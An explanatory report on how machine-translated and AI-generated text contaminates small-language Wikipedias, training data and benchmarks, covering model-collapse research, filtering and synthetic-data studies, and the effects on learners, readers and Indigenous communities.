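Machine text in the training data doesn't have to make each model worse than the last. Editors can break the loop by deleting the page, and developers can break it by filtering the page out of the training data. The loop also weakens if translation software improves for other reasons, because new articles will then be better than the old ones. The Māori model that Zamir and colleagues adapted was trained partly on machine-translated text, and its translations still improved a great deal.

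### How much do models rely on Wikipedia?

Google's multilingual BERT and Facebook's XLM, two influential models from 2019, were trained on Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues note that multilingual BERT was apparently trained on the raw Cebuano, Swedish, Dutch and Vietnamese editions, which would have included millions of articles written by bots.

Developers have since turned to Common Crawl for most of their text, but Wikipedia still affects what they take from it. A widely used program for sorting Common Crawl by language was trained on Wikipedia. Some developers also use Wikipedia as a standard for good writing and keep the web pages that most resemble it. If a Wikipedia edition is full of mistranslations, both methods could favour similar text.

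Newer models seem to have trained on the small Wikipedia editions too. When Tatariya and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model further on Wikipedia text, its prediction errors were low within the first few hundred steps. They took this as a sign that the model had trained on Wikipedia before.

*m3BERT* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model that relied on Wikipedia for its languages other than English. It trained first on about 100 billion tokens of English web text, then on about 20 billion tokens from the 100 Wikipedias with the most articles, and finally on search and advertising records. To keep English from dominating the Wikipedia stage, the developers raised each language's share of the data, P(L), to the power of 0.7:

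P′(L) ∝ P(L)^0.7

A language with 1% as much data as English then comes up about 4% as often as English, instead of 1%.

In the published table of the twenty most heavily sampled languages, Cebuano is at 20.33%, behind English at 20.99% and ahead of German at 11.89%. Egyptian Arabic is tenth, ahead of Japanese and Chinese. Waray, another edition written mostly by bots, is ahead of standard Arabic.

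The percentages must be wrong, because those for the top twenty languages alone add up to about 185%. The ranking and the ratios are still informative. The Swedish, Dutch and Vietnamese figures are 0.55, 0.48 and 0.34 times the Cebuano one. The formula would give 0.55, 0.47 and 0.34 if the developers had applied it to the number of articles in each edition, so it looks as if they weighted languages by number of articles rather than amount of text. A three-sentence bot article would then count as much as a long English article.

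The model has helped Bing, Microsoft's search engine, match searches to advertisers' keywords since June 2025, and it handles over 25,000 searches a second. It turns text into lists of numbers and doesn't write articles, so it can't put bad Cebuano back on Wikipedia. The final training stage was far larger than the Wikipedia one and may have undone much of the effect. But the table shows that a developer in the mid-2020s could give one bot's output almost as much weight as the English Wikipedia.

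### What is model collapse?

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Rare words and constructions tend to disappear first, since a model's output contains fewer of them than its training text did.

An example shows why this happens even if each model fits its data well. Suppose a model only has to learn how sentence lengths vary, and the lengths follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The first model takes n real sentences and calculates the average and variance (a measure of spread) of their lengths. It then generates n new lengths from the curve with that average and variance. The second model fits a curve to those, and so on.

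The variance shrinks slightly each time because a sample's own average is always in the middle of the sample. The lengths are therefore a little closer to it than to the true average. For any sample of lengths x:

Σ(x − true average)² = Σ(x − sample average)² + n(sample average − true average)²

If the true variance is σ², the left side is nσ² on average and the last term is σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term. Dividing by n gives the fitted variance, which is on average (1 − 1/n) times the true one. After t generations:

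expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With 100 sentences per generation, about 37% of the variance in sentence length is left after 100 generations. With 1,000 sentences, about 90% is left. The models lose the mixture of short and long sentences, and because the average length also drifts at random, they may produce mostly short ones or mostly long ones.

These percentages are averages over many possible runs, and a few runs that happen to keep high variance pull them up. In a typical run with 100 sentences, only about 13% of the variance is left.

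Rare words disappear for a similar reason. Suppose an old term for sea ice makes up one in every 10,000 words on average, and treat each word of a text as an independent draw. A million-word text will almost certainly contain the term, but a 10,000-word text has about a 37% chance of lacking it. For a text of 5,800 words, the usable size of the Twi Wikipedia in 2019, the chance is 56%. A model trained only on a text without the term can't pass it on to the next model.

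### Does the real text stay in the mix?

In the example, each generation's output replaces the text before it. Shumailov and colleagues used the same basic arrangement in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), the paper that made the problem widely known. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), their models didn't collapse.

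The sentence-length example gives the same result. Suppose each generation adds 100 new lengths to the pool and the next model fits a curve to the whole pool. At generation k, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(100k²), so it falls more slowly as each new batch becomes a smaller part of the pool. After 100 generations, only 1% of the pool is real, but about 98% of the variance is left, compared with 37% when each batch replaces the last.

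The web is closer to the second arrangement, since old pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), later research found that collapse depends on how people generate the text and how much human data they keep.

Keeping the real text is less reassuring for a small language. The example assumes that each model makes only random errors, and that the first one learns from real text well enough to produce more like it. A chatbot that writes false Cree hasn't learned the language that well even in the first generation. Its errors aren't random either, because the same program will tend to repeat the same wrong word. If a Wikipedia edition keeps its 1,000 good articles and gains 1,000 bad ones, half the articles a model learns from there are bad. Small languages could therefore suffer from contaminated text without model collapse in the strict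 sense.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested how grammar changes over ten generations of training language models on machine-generated text. They had two mid-sized models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each write 50,000 passages. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those passages, had it write 50,000 more, and repeated the process. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, and regular word forms replaced irregular ones, like "creeped" replacing "crept". Irregular forms also gave way to regular ones in German and Turkish.

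One measure was how consistently English sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped after three generations might have thought the model was improving. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) also found that unchecked training on a model's own output reduces the structural richness of the language.

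Guo and colleagues then tried keeping only 70% of each generation's passages. This prevented the decline when they kept the best passages, but not when they chose at random. They used a larger language model to pick the best passages by checking whether a reader could answer questions about them, whether they contradicted themselves and whether a summary kept their meaning. This works in English, but no available model could be trusted to do it in Inuktitut or Plains Cree, so speakers would have to read the passages themselves.

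### Are small languages hit hardest?

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that model collapse will reach small languages first and do the most damage there. They mainly make a case and don't try to measure the effect. Part of their argument is that a small language is itself a rare pattern in a multilingual model's training text, so if collapse removes rare patterns, it should remove Albanian before French.

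Jarvis and colleagues expect the amount of real text in a language to depend on its community's resources, while generated text takes so few resources to produce that its amount will depend more on population. Suppose one language has a million real pages and ten million speakers, while another has a thousand real pages and a million speakers. If every ten speakers generate one page, the first language gains a million generated pages, which make up half of its total. The second gains 100,000, which make up 99% of its total.

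Jarvis and colleagues also expect contaminated text to increase the amount of data needed to improve a system. In a theoretical model they cite, cutting a system's error tenfold normally takes ten times as much data, but it takes a hundred times as much if a tenth of the data is synthetic. Communities with little money can't easily collect that much real text, so they may turn to generated text. Jarvis and colleagues fear that some will have to "poison their data" to keep their language from shrinking further as a share of what models train on.

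The argument about rarity is plausible, but the one about population depends on who uses these tools. Communities that have few devices, or whose languages chatbots handle badly, may generate much less text than expected for their population. Most of the bad text in small Wikipedias seems to come from outsiders anyway. The web estimates don't separate out small languages, so they can't settle the question.

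The argument that contaminated text makes later models worse is weaker. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical model may be pessimistic, and the ceiling it describes appears only when developers have a lot of data. They also note that if every language had the same share of synthetic text, collapse might at first be worse for the large languages.

#### The GPT-2 test

The paper includes one small experiment with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers calculated the perplexity of sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability. English and French had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian. The researchers then generated text in each language and added it to the real sentences. Perplexity fell for every language, and the languages' perplexities began to overlap.

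Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it is weak evidence for their position. The caption of their graph gives 15,000 sentences per language and 5,000 generated ones, while the main text gives 16,000 and 2,000. Swedish and Polish changed the most, although both have far more text online than Albanian. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English, so its perplexity partly reflects how much a language differs from English.

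A bigger problem is that the experiment, as described, uses one fixed model to measure the perplexity of a mixture of real and generated sentences, and doesn't train a new model on the mixture. A model assigns fairly high probability to its own output, so adding that output should lower the perplexity whether or not a later model would forget anything. A better test would train a second model on the mixture and have speakers check its Albanian.

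#### Reasons to expect less damage

Jarvis and colleagues discuss several objections to their view. In some experiments, models stabilised after several generations, and the most extreme collapses have tended to involve small datasets. With enough real data, machine text might never overwhelm the models. Collapse may also add little to the existing gap between rich and poor communities, and researchers may be mistaking that gap for collapse.

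Another objection comes from experiments on how people pass languages on. When one group of learners teaches the next, the language often becomes more regular and easier to learn. Repeated training might have a similar effect on models and remove mistakes, since errors can take many forms and no single one should become common.

That is less likely to hold for a small language with only one or two translation programs. If the main program translates the Fulfulde word for January as "June", the same mistake will appear on every page people make with it. Regularity isn't always desirable either, because the correct form of a Cree verb may not fit the patterns a model has learned.

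Jarvis and colleagues also respond to Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), who argue that researchers use "model collapse" for several different problems and exaggerate the danger, and who suggest that people might train trillions of models before noticing any collapse. Jarvis and colleagues reply that this assumes a great deal of real data, which many languages don't have. They seem right that forecasts based on English don't carry over, but that doesn't show how fast the damage would happen in any particular small language.

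### Does removing the bad text help?

Tatariya and colleagues tested this more directly by training models in three ways on Wikipedia text, with and without their filters. The results depended on how much text a language had and whether the model had already been trained on other languages.

In the first experiment, they trained a separate small model from scratch for each of 50 languages and tested how well it sorted texts by topic. For most languages, filtering changed the score by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cebuano was an exception. Its score improved by 12%, which they attribute mostly to removing repetitive bot articles.

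Acehnese got worse by 0.12. The filters had removed 54% of its articles and 42% of its characters, but the language had only about 13,000 articles to begin with, compared with Cebuano's six million. Repetitive text still contains some vocabulary and grammar, and a model with very little else to learn from may need it.

In the second experiment, the researchers took XLM-R, a model already trained on about 100 other languages, and trained it further on Wikipedias that were new to it. This time, filtering improved the Acehnese score by 0.08. A model already trained on related languages probably needs less text, so the quality of that text matters more. On a separate reading test, filtering helped in all but one of the languages.

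The third experiment trained a single model on the 100 largest Wikipedias, as Google had done for multilingual BERT. Most differences were again under 0.05. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, nearly every language did worse with filtering, though never by more than 0.03.

Smaller datasets usually make models worse, so the researchers also made versions the same size as the filtered ones by removing articles at random. Models trained on the random versions did considerably worse on average than those trained on the filtered versions. This is good evidence that the filters removed text of little value.

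The filters can easily miss mistranslations and leave them in both the filtered and unfiltered training text, so comparing the resulting models isn't good evidence about the effect of mistranslations. The tests also measured how well the models sort and understand text, not how well they write it. A model can recognise an article about football from a few correct words, even if every sentence has bad grammar.

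### When does machine-made text help?

Developers often deliberately train translation software on machine-made text, called synthetic data. In a common method called back-translation, a machine translates real sentences from the small language into English. The software then learns to translate this flawed English back into the original sentences, which people wrote. The errors are all in the English, so they don't teach the software to write the small language badly.

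De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, used a riskier method, in which the text in the small language was machine-made. GPT-4o translated English speeches from the European Parliament into seven languages, producing more than two million sentence pairs for each. The researchers then used the pairs to further train several translation systems, including OPUS-MT, a family of free translation models, and NLLB, a Meta model that covers 200 languages. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the output matches a human translation.

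| English into | OPUS-MT before | OPUS-MT after | Change | Change for NLLB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scottish Gaelic | 41.6 | 52.1 | +10.5 | +1.9 |
| Georgian | 42.7 | 50.2 | +7.5 | +4.4 |
| Somali | 44.2 | 46.4 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Icelandic | 52.0 | 53.8 | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| Basque | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | +4.3 |
| Macedonian | 64.5 | 62.0 | −2.5 | +2.2 |
| Ukrainian | 60.1 | 57.0 | −3.2 | +2.7 |

The text could help even when much of it was bad. A native speaker judged about 40% of a sample of the Georgian sentences unacceptable, yet Georgian gained 7.5 points with OPUS-MT. Speakers rated over 92% of the Macedonian and Ukrainian samples highly, but those were the two languages whose scores fell. OPUS-MT had already been trained on a fair amount of real text in both, so there was more room for its translations to get worse. De Gibert and colleagues conclude that the less real data a language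 has, the more noise its translation software can tolerate.

In the three languages where a comparison was possible, small systems trained on real sentence pairs from the web still beat those trained on the synthetic pairs. Systems trained on both did best, which is roughly what one would expect from the experiments on keeping real data.

These results don't show that the translations would satisfy a speaker. The researchers couldn't find anyone to check the Scottish Gaelic or Somali sentences, and GPT-4o may have trained on the test they used. Instead of translating, GPT-4o sometimes wrote, in the target language, that its training data ended in October 2023. It did this about 9,000 times in Georgian and 4,000 in Ukrainian, so the researchers removed every line in those languages that contained "2023".

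#### Sentences from grammar books

Linguists have written grammar books for many endangered languages that GPT-4o cannot handle. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can turn such books into training data. The researchers extracted example sentences, word lists and grammatical rules from a book on each of three languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then replaced one word in each sentence and applied the rules to make the new word fit. The researchers trained the same model on the results and compared it with a version trained only on the book's real sentences.

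They repeated this with 32 combinations of settings, such as whether to replace nouns or verbs and how many new sentences to make. They tested translation into English, scored on a similar scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Real sentences only | Average with synthetic data | Best combination | Combinations that beat real sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kalamang (Indonesia) | 12.7 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 75% |
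| Tuatschin (Switzerland) | 26.4 | 25.4 | 31.7 | 59% |
| Mandan (United States) | 13.1 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 16% |

The averages are a fairer guide than the best combinations, because the best of 32 attempts will usually look good partly by luck. Only Kalamang's average improved. Even for Kalamang, an ordinary Gemini model given sections of the grammar book with each question scored much higher, at 27.8.

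Mandan is a language of North Dakota in which, as in Inuktitut, one word can express a whole sentence. With 20 synthetic variants of each original sentence, all the combinations did worse than real sentences alone. The model had started producing grammatical notes instead of translations. Some of the synthetic sentences were also ungrammatical, such as those that gave a verb that can't take an object an ending meant for verbs that do.

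Ravikumar and colleagues didn't test translation into the three languages and had no native speakers evaluate the results. They decided not to release the translation systems, because the translations weren't good enough to use without checks by the communities.

#### Training on translated text

Language models can benefit from translated text too, although it affects how they write. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) trained models on English text machine-translated into Indonesian and Tamil, then on a smaller amount of text originally written in those languages. These models often did better than ones trained only on original text. But tasks that depend on culture, such as recognising abusive language, needed more original text.

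Translated writing tends to have a narrower vocabulary than original writing and to follow the source language's phrasing, traits researchers call "translationese". *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) found that models trained on translated text were worse at predicting original text and at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a huge collection of translated training text in 36 languages, recommends using it to supplement original text, not replace it. Translated text did improve results in its Norwegian tests, but the gains may have come entirely from the better quality of the English originals.

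#### Why hidden text is different

The developers in these studies knew which sentences were machine-made, so they could check a sample, remove the lines about October 2023, or leave the synthetic text out and see whether the results improved. De Gibert and colleagues put their data in SynOPUS, a public collection for synthetic translations, so later developers will know the data is synthetic.

A developer who downloads a contaminated Wikipedia can't do any of this. The machine-generated articles look as if speakers wrote them, so the developer may even give them extra weight, thinking they are the best text available. There may be no English original to compare them with. If OPUS-MT got worse in Macedonian because of hidden machine-generated text in its training data, its developers would have had trouble finding the cause. The successful experiments support careful use of synthetic data,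 but they don't show that contamination is harmless.

### Would anyone notice a worse model?

Developers judge models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. In small languages, these are often machine-made too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists every pairing of a benchmark with a language and finds that 56% rely on translated content. For 36% of the languages, only one benchmark exists, so if it is bad, nobody has a reliable score for that language.

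Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked samples from 12 test sets in Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, marked each question as valid, flawed or severely flawed. Severe flaws included wrong answers and very poor translations.

| Test set | How it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | No valid questions in a sample of 250 |
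| MMLU | Machine translation | Under 10% valid, in a sample of only 28 |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine translation | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation with localised names | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | Questions written by a language model | Under half valid |
| WinoGrande | Human translation, adapted for Iceland | No severely flawed questions |

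Miðeind is an Icelandic language technology company, and EuroEval is a project that ranks models in European languages. Each has an Icelandic version of ARC, a set of American school science questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both. One question in EuroEval's version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Miðeind's version changed people's names to Icelandic ones. In a question about pasteurisation, Louis Pasteur became "Louis Guðmundsson", which hides the link between his name and the process.

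Tests described as human-translated may also contain machine translation. Fluent translators were supposed to translate all of Belebele, a reading test. But in the Icelandic version, the answer marked correct for one question about countries is *kalkúnn*, which means the bird, not the country Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used translation software.

The raters knew which sets were machine-made, which may have influenced their ratings, and their agreement on three of the sets was questionable. For HellaSwag, though, they disagreed only about how bad the questions were. The ratings don't measure whether the errors change which models score highest. A model can often guess the right answer to a badly translated question, so some rankings may stay the same.

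Still, these tests are poorly suited to finding damage from contaminated text. If a model has learned unnatural Icelandic from machine translations, it may do well on questions written in the same unnatural Icelandic. *MultiSynt/MT* raises a similar concern about its own results. Models trained on translated text share an English frame of reference with translated tests, and multiple-choice scores don't measure how fluently a model writes, so a score could go up while the model's writing got worse.

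Icelandic is also better off than most small languages because it has a language technology company and university linguists who can find these errors and report them. For many of the languages with a single test set, probably no speaker has read the questions.

### Has anyone shown the whole loop?

None of these studies traces an error from a published page into a model's training data and back into newly published text. Tatariya and colleagues changed the Wikipedia text that models trained on, but the models didn't write new articles. Guo and colleagues followed ten generations of writing, but only in languages with plenty of text and never through a real website. Cebuano has a bot-written Wikipedia edition that one model sampled heavily, but there is no evidence that the model's Cebuano suffered. False Plains Cree has appeared in ChatGPT's output and in books, but there is no evidence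 that either came from earlier false Cree in the training data. ChatGPT could have produced the same nonsense simply because it had too little real Cree to learn from.

The main obstacle to answering this question is that a model with too little data and a model with bad data can both write gibberish, so researchers can't identify the cause from bad output alone. They would need an error distinctive enough to trace, such as an invented word that appeared on one Wikipedia page on a known date. They could then check whether models trained on later copies of that Wikipedia edition use the word while models trained on earlier copies don't, and whether the word turns up on new pages. Wikipedia keeps old versions of most pages, and some developers publish their training data, so this should be possible for at least a few languages.

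The Scots Wikipedia would be a good place to start testing whether a model picks up false words from a small Wikipedia and passes them on. The American teenager's invented spellings were on the site for years before editors began removing them in 2020, and many are probably distinctive enough to search for. A person wrote them, so the test wouldn't show that machine text caused the first error.

In a simpler, controlled experiment, researchers could train two small models on the same text in one language, with known mistranslations added to one model's training text, and ask speakers to compare what the models write. Training models of the size that Tatariya and colleagues used takes little computing power. Finding speakers with enough time would be harder, particularly in languages where the same few people are already correcting Wikipedia, teaching classes and checking dictionaries.

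## What does it do to speakers, learners and communities?

The clearest harm is to learners, who can pick up false words and later have to unlearn them. Speakers also describe readers giving up on their language online, articles about farming that make no sense, long hours of unpaid correction, and the insult of seeing their language turned into nonsense. Almost all of this evidence is testimony from speakers, teachers and linguists. No study seems to have measured whether contaminated text changes how people speak, so the claim that it does rests on expert opinion alone.

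### Learners who memorise false words

Someone who had been watching Ojibwe lessons online searched for more material and found a chatbot for translating English into Ojibwe. They brought it to a June 2026 workshop on AI and Indigenous languages, where another participant knew enough Ojibwe to test it. According to *Ojibwe Chat*, the workshop's account of the test, the chatbot mistranslated "I know him" as *niminwendaan* and included a pronunciation guide. When the tester objected, it apologised and gave two more wrong translations, *nindinaan* and *nindinawem*.

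A learner would have had no reason to object to the first answer. The chatbot's page didn't list its developer, and when participants asked the chatbot who had built it, it named OpenAI. They concluded that it was a general-purpose model with an Ojibwe label. A chatbot's answer about its own origins is weak evidence, but the label could mislead a learner no matter who built the chatbot.

Richard Compton, a linguist at the University of Quebec in Montreal, reviewed an Inuktitut phrasebook of the kind sold on Amazon and found it to be nonsense. He told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that young people who want to learn their community's language might turn to such books or to ChatGPT and make matters worse. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who bought the false Ojibwe verb book, has the same worry about Anishinaabemowin. She told Becking that new learners may become "hurt and discouraged" when they try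 to use what they have learned. Neither describes a particular learner this has happened to.

Small errors can also mislead learners. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, notes that language models leave out the Hawaiian ʻokina, the mark for a consonant made by briefly closing the throat. Without it, *koʻu* ("my") becomes *kou* ("your"), so a learner who copies the text may be practising the wrong word.

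Knight (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, argues that AI feedback on language exercises can look helpful while giving the wrong cause for an error, and that even teachers may find this hard to detect. The paper covers language learning in general, and teachers of a small language may also have fewer reference books to check the feedback against.

### Why a reviving language is more exposed

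A child who grows up speaking Igbo hears correct sentences all day, so a bad web page is unlikely to affect the child's Igbo much. The same is true of most children in Greenland, who grow up speaking Greenlandic. But someone learning a language that few people still speak may have only a weekly class, a few recordings and whatever turns up in a search. If a word they find online is wrong, they may never come across the right one.

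About one in 150 people in the Cherokee Nation speaks Cherokee, so many learners there won't have a speaker in the family. In Ontario, Kimberly Snake leads language work for the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians, which represents eight First Nations. *Startling and Depressing* (Murray, 2026) reports that she used those two words to describe how few highly proficient speakers there are. Many learners also live far from the remaining speakers. Kevin Lewis, the Cree teacher who checked the adjectives book, told APTN News that Cree people live in cities and towns as well as First Nations, and that the false books show how much they need more language programmes.

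Reviving a language also depends on learners becoming teachers. If a learner memorises a false word and later teaches it to fifteen children, those children may have no grandparent at home who would correct it. Pine (2026), writing with two organisations that support Indigenous languages, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* that false information can do disproportionate harm where few fluent speakers are left.

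Noah Haalilio Solomon, who teaches Hawaiian at the University of Hawaiʻi and found the incomprehensible words on the Hawaiian Wikipedia, fears that people will take those pages for real Hawaiian. The language nearly died out before activists and teachers began to revive it, and Solomon told MIT Technology Review that bad text makes this already hard work harder. CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) reports similar concerns about AI-generated dictionaries and supposed teachings of elders.

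These people know the languages and the learners, and their reasoning is plausible. But they are predicting what learners will do, and recent research on learners doesn't test that prediction. *Analyzing Information-Seeking Behaviors in a Hakka AI Chatbot* (2025), for example, sorted the questions people asked a chatbot for Hakka, a Chinese language, but didn't measure whether they learned anything false.

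A direct test would have to follow learners who do and don't use machine-made material, and have fluent speakers assess both groups. Even then, the effect of bad text would be hard to separate from that of English, because adults who learn an Indigenous language often carry over English word order and sounds, and did so long before chatbots.

### Readers who give up

Fluent speakers are unlikely to learn false words from a bad article, but they may stop reading. Lucy Iwuala, who contributes to the Igbo Wikipedia, told MIT Technology Review that bad translations put readers off. Most Igbo speakers who are online can also read English and can easily switch to the English article. Readers who do this a few times have little reason to try the Igbo version again, and losing them probably means fewer future editors.

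In Eurac Research's *Greenland*, the researcher Mattia Zeba argues that nonsensical machine-generated text is especially damaging where another language already dominates. Greenlandic is official, but upper secondary schools teach mainly in Danish, and the University of Greenland uses mostly Danish and English. In Zeba's view, the internet could have given people more chances to use Greenlandic, but if the Greenlandic text there is nonsense, readers have one more reason to use Danish. The piece has no figures on what Greenlanders read.

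The Cascade, a Canadian student newspaper, reports a concern that large amounts of AI-generated text draw attention away from authentic Indigenous material. Researchers could check whether readers of a bad Igbo Wikipedia article are more likely than other readers to switch to English, but they would need more detailed records than the page-view totals Wikipedia publishes for every edition.

Readers can also lose interest because there is nothing to read, and deleting every doubtful page would not help them. Millions of people speak Fon, but Bonaventure Dossou, whose mother is one of them, found that a popular AI model described it as "a fictional language", according to *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*.

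### Wrong practical information

Abdulkadir Abdulkadir, an agricultural planner in northern Nigeria, edits the Fulfulde Wikipedia and recommends it to farmers in remote villages, who have few other written sources in their language. He told MIT Technology Review that a machine-translated article could easily harm the farmers. He also said he had to repair an article on cowpeas, an important crop in the region, because most of it was unreadable.

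Translation software has confused the Fulfulde names of the months, so an article's advice to sow in June could become advice to sow in January, during the dry season. An experienced farmer would ignore that, but a wrong dose for an unfamiliar pesticide would be more dangerous because the farmer would have nothing to compare it with. Abdulkadir warns about what could happen, but there is no documented case of a lost crop.

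The best-known example of garbled official information may not involve AI. After a typhoon hit western Alaska in September 2022, the US disaster agency FEMA paid a Californian company $5,116 to translate instructions on applying for aid into Alaska Native languages. *'Your husband is a polar bear, skinny'* (Thiessen, 2023) takes its name from one of the translations. Another document was entirely in Inuktitut, the wrong language for Alaska.

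The linguist Gary Holton searched an online archive and found many of the words from these texts in stories and memories that a researcher had collected across the Bering Strait in the 1940s. Holton thinks the company took words from that collection and put them in random order. Pine describes the texts as "believed to be AI-translated". Holton's explanation fits them better, but the company never explained how it had made them.

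FEMA said that nobody was denied aid because of the errors, and a state official said they caused no delays. Both had an interest in saying so, but people could also apply in person or by phone, and Holton noted that many residents can complete a form in English. FEMA told High Country News that it now uses only Alaska-based companies for these languages and has a second person check every translation.

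The danger is greater when a mistake needs to be corrected immediately. In *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026), Catherine Greenwood, who chairs the board responsible for promoting the language, sees a very high risk in using AI-generated signing for health care and trials. She also advises people who learn signs from AI to ask whether Deaf people helped make it.

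### Who does the correcting?

Abdulkadir spends about three hours a day correcting Fulfulde articles. That comes to nearly 1,100 unpaid hours a year, more than half of a full-time job. Igbo volunteers organise some of the work as events. Planet Wikimedia (2026) describes a 72-hour online session in May 2026, where the organisers taught people to correct errors and put quality ahead of the number of edits. Events like this also train new editors, but the volunteers could have spent the time writing about subjects that no English article covers.

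Machine text can need a lot of correction. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes software for Indian schools that writes lesson plans in English and translates them into Kannada. Reviewers had to change more than 95% of the text blocks in the Kannada plans before teachers saw them. Some changes may have been small, since altering one word would count. Kannada has tens of millions of speakers, but few small languages could find reviewers for a similar project.

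Correcting a machine translation doesn't always make it better, and speakers may still find the edited page unnatural. In *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages*, El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat (2026) compared Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu machine translations on Wikipedia with the versions that editors published. On average, an automatic quality score barely changed after editing, and some edits made the text less fluent. The score may have missed real improvements, because such scores are often unreliable in these languages.

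### Being misrepresented

Garbled text can harm speakers even if nobody believes it. Julia Jimmie, a Yup'ik translator at a public radio station in Alaska, recognised the words in the FEMA documents, but they were jumbled together. She told High Country News that it made her think somebody had assumed "nobody spoke or understood our language anymore". The documents reminded Tara Sweeney, an Iñupiaq former government official, that her mother had been beaten at school for speaking her language, and now the same government was handing out gibberish as an Alaska Native language.

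Holton objected to the use of the old stories themselves. The people who told them expected others to learn from their words, but a contractor had scrambled those words. These reactions are evidence of how people respond to nonsense in an Indigenous language, whether or not a machine wrote it.

Teachers connect AI-generated text with past harms to their communities. McLeod-Shabogesic links the false Ojibwe book to the residential and day schools where Indigenous children in Canada suffered for speaking their languages. She calls the languages a sacred gift and the sale of false versions cruel. Solomon says the Hawaiian Wikipedia was painful to read because it was a reminder of earlier appropriation.

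Accurate text can misrepresent people too. Up Here warns that someone who asks ChatGPT for an Algonquin story may get a similar Cree one with no mention of the difference. A reader who knows neither nation would think they had learned something about the Algonquin.

### The case for imperfect translation

Many speakers, including some who edit the affected Wikipedias, want machine translation. The Igbo Wikimedia group began in 2018 because its founders saw how little information there was in Igbo. One of them, Tochi, told Rising Voices that people who can get information in Igbo will make better use of the digital world. *Content Translation tool*, a set of training slides for Igbo editors, describes Wikipedia's translation tool as essential to the edition's growth and shows editors how to avoid common errors. This is compatible with Iwuala's complaint, because the tool can save careful editors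 hours even if others use it to publish nonsense.

The Wikipedia in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had only 217 articles when *Lesan* (2021) described a new translation system for Tigrinya and Amharic. The developers wanted it to help human translators bring more of the web into both languages, so a speaker would still be responsible for the result.

Another option is to translate an article when a reader asks for it. A Wikimedia Phabricator ticket describes a trial of this on the Igbo Wikipedia. The developers chose that edition because its editors already used the translation software often. Readers open the translation on a special page, so it needn't become an article that later readers mistake for a speaker's work.

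*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) reports how 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas, including Quechua, Maya and Zapotec speakers, answered questions about machine translation. A strong majority thought it would benefit their language. They mentioned hospitals, government offices and teaching, and some thought it would raise the language's status. Fourteen favoured using it for medicine and health, although one person listed that among the subjects machines should not translate.

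The participants were almost evenly split on whether to release an experimental system, with about 55% in favour. One opponent feared that "the learners would learn in the wrong way", while supporters mostly expected a poor system to improve with corrections. The participants were volunteers whom the researchers found online or already knew, so they may be more interested in technology than their neighbours.

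A Cherokee survey had very different results. *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports on 91 people surveyed at a community celebration in June 2026, including elders, speakers and learners. Opponents of using generative AI to teach Cherokee outnumbered supporters four to one. Some respondents saw benefits, such as more practice material and help for people who have trouble communicating. The most common written objection was the environmental impact of data centres, so improving the models' Cherokee wouldn't satisfy everyone.

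The two surveys don't contradict each other, since one asked about translation and the other about teaching, where a wrong word does more lasting damage, and neither used a random sample. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), a much larger survey, suggests that attitudes also depend on how endangered a language is. Speakers of endangered languages were generally more positive about language technology than other respondents, but speakers of moribund languages, which are close to disappearing, were less so, possibly because a translation program is of little use to someone who has hardly anyone left to speak the language with.

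Learners may be the keenest users of language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared how AI developers, professional translators, translation companies and language learners talk about translation software, and found that learners were the most positive about language models. The discussions were mostly about large languages, where the models work well. A learner of Ojibwe may be just as enthusiastic about a tool that works much less well. *SMOL* (2025), a collection of professional translations in 115 under-represented languages, expects the collection to do more good than harm, but warns that people may overestimate the quality of the machine translations it makes possible.

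Pine adds that a company might demonstrate a tool in English without telling a community that the tool probably won't work as well in the community's language. Money and attention may then go to software instead of the classes and community work that keep people speaking the language.

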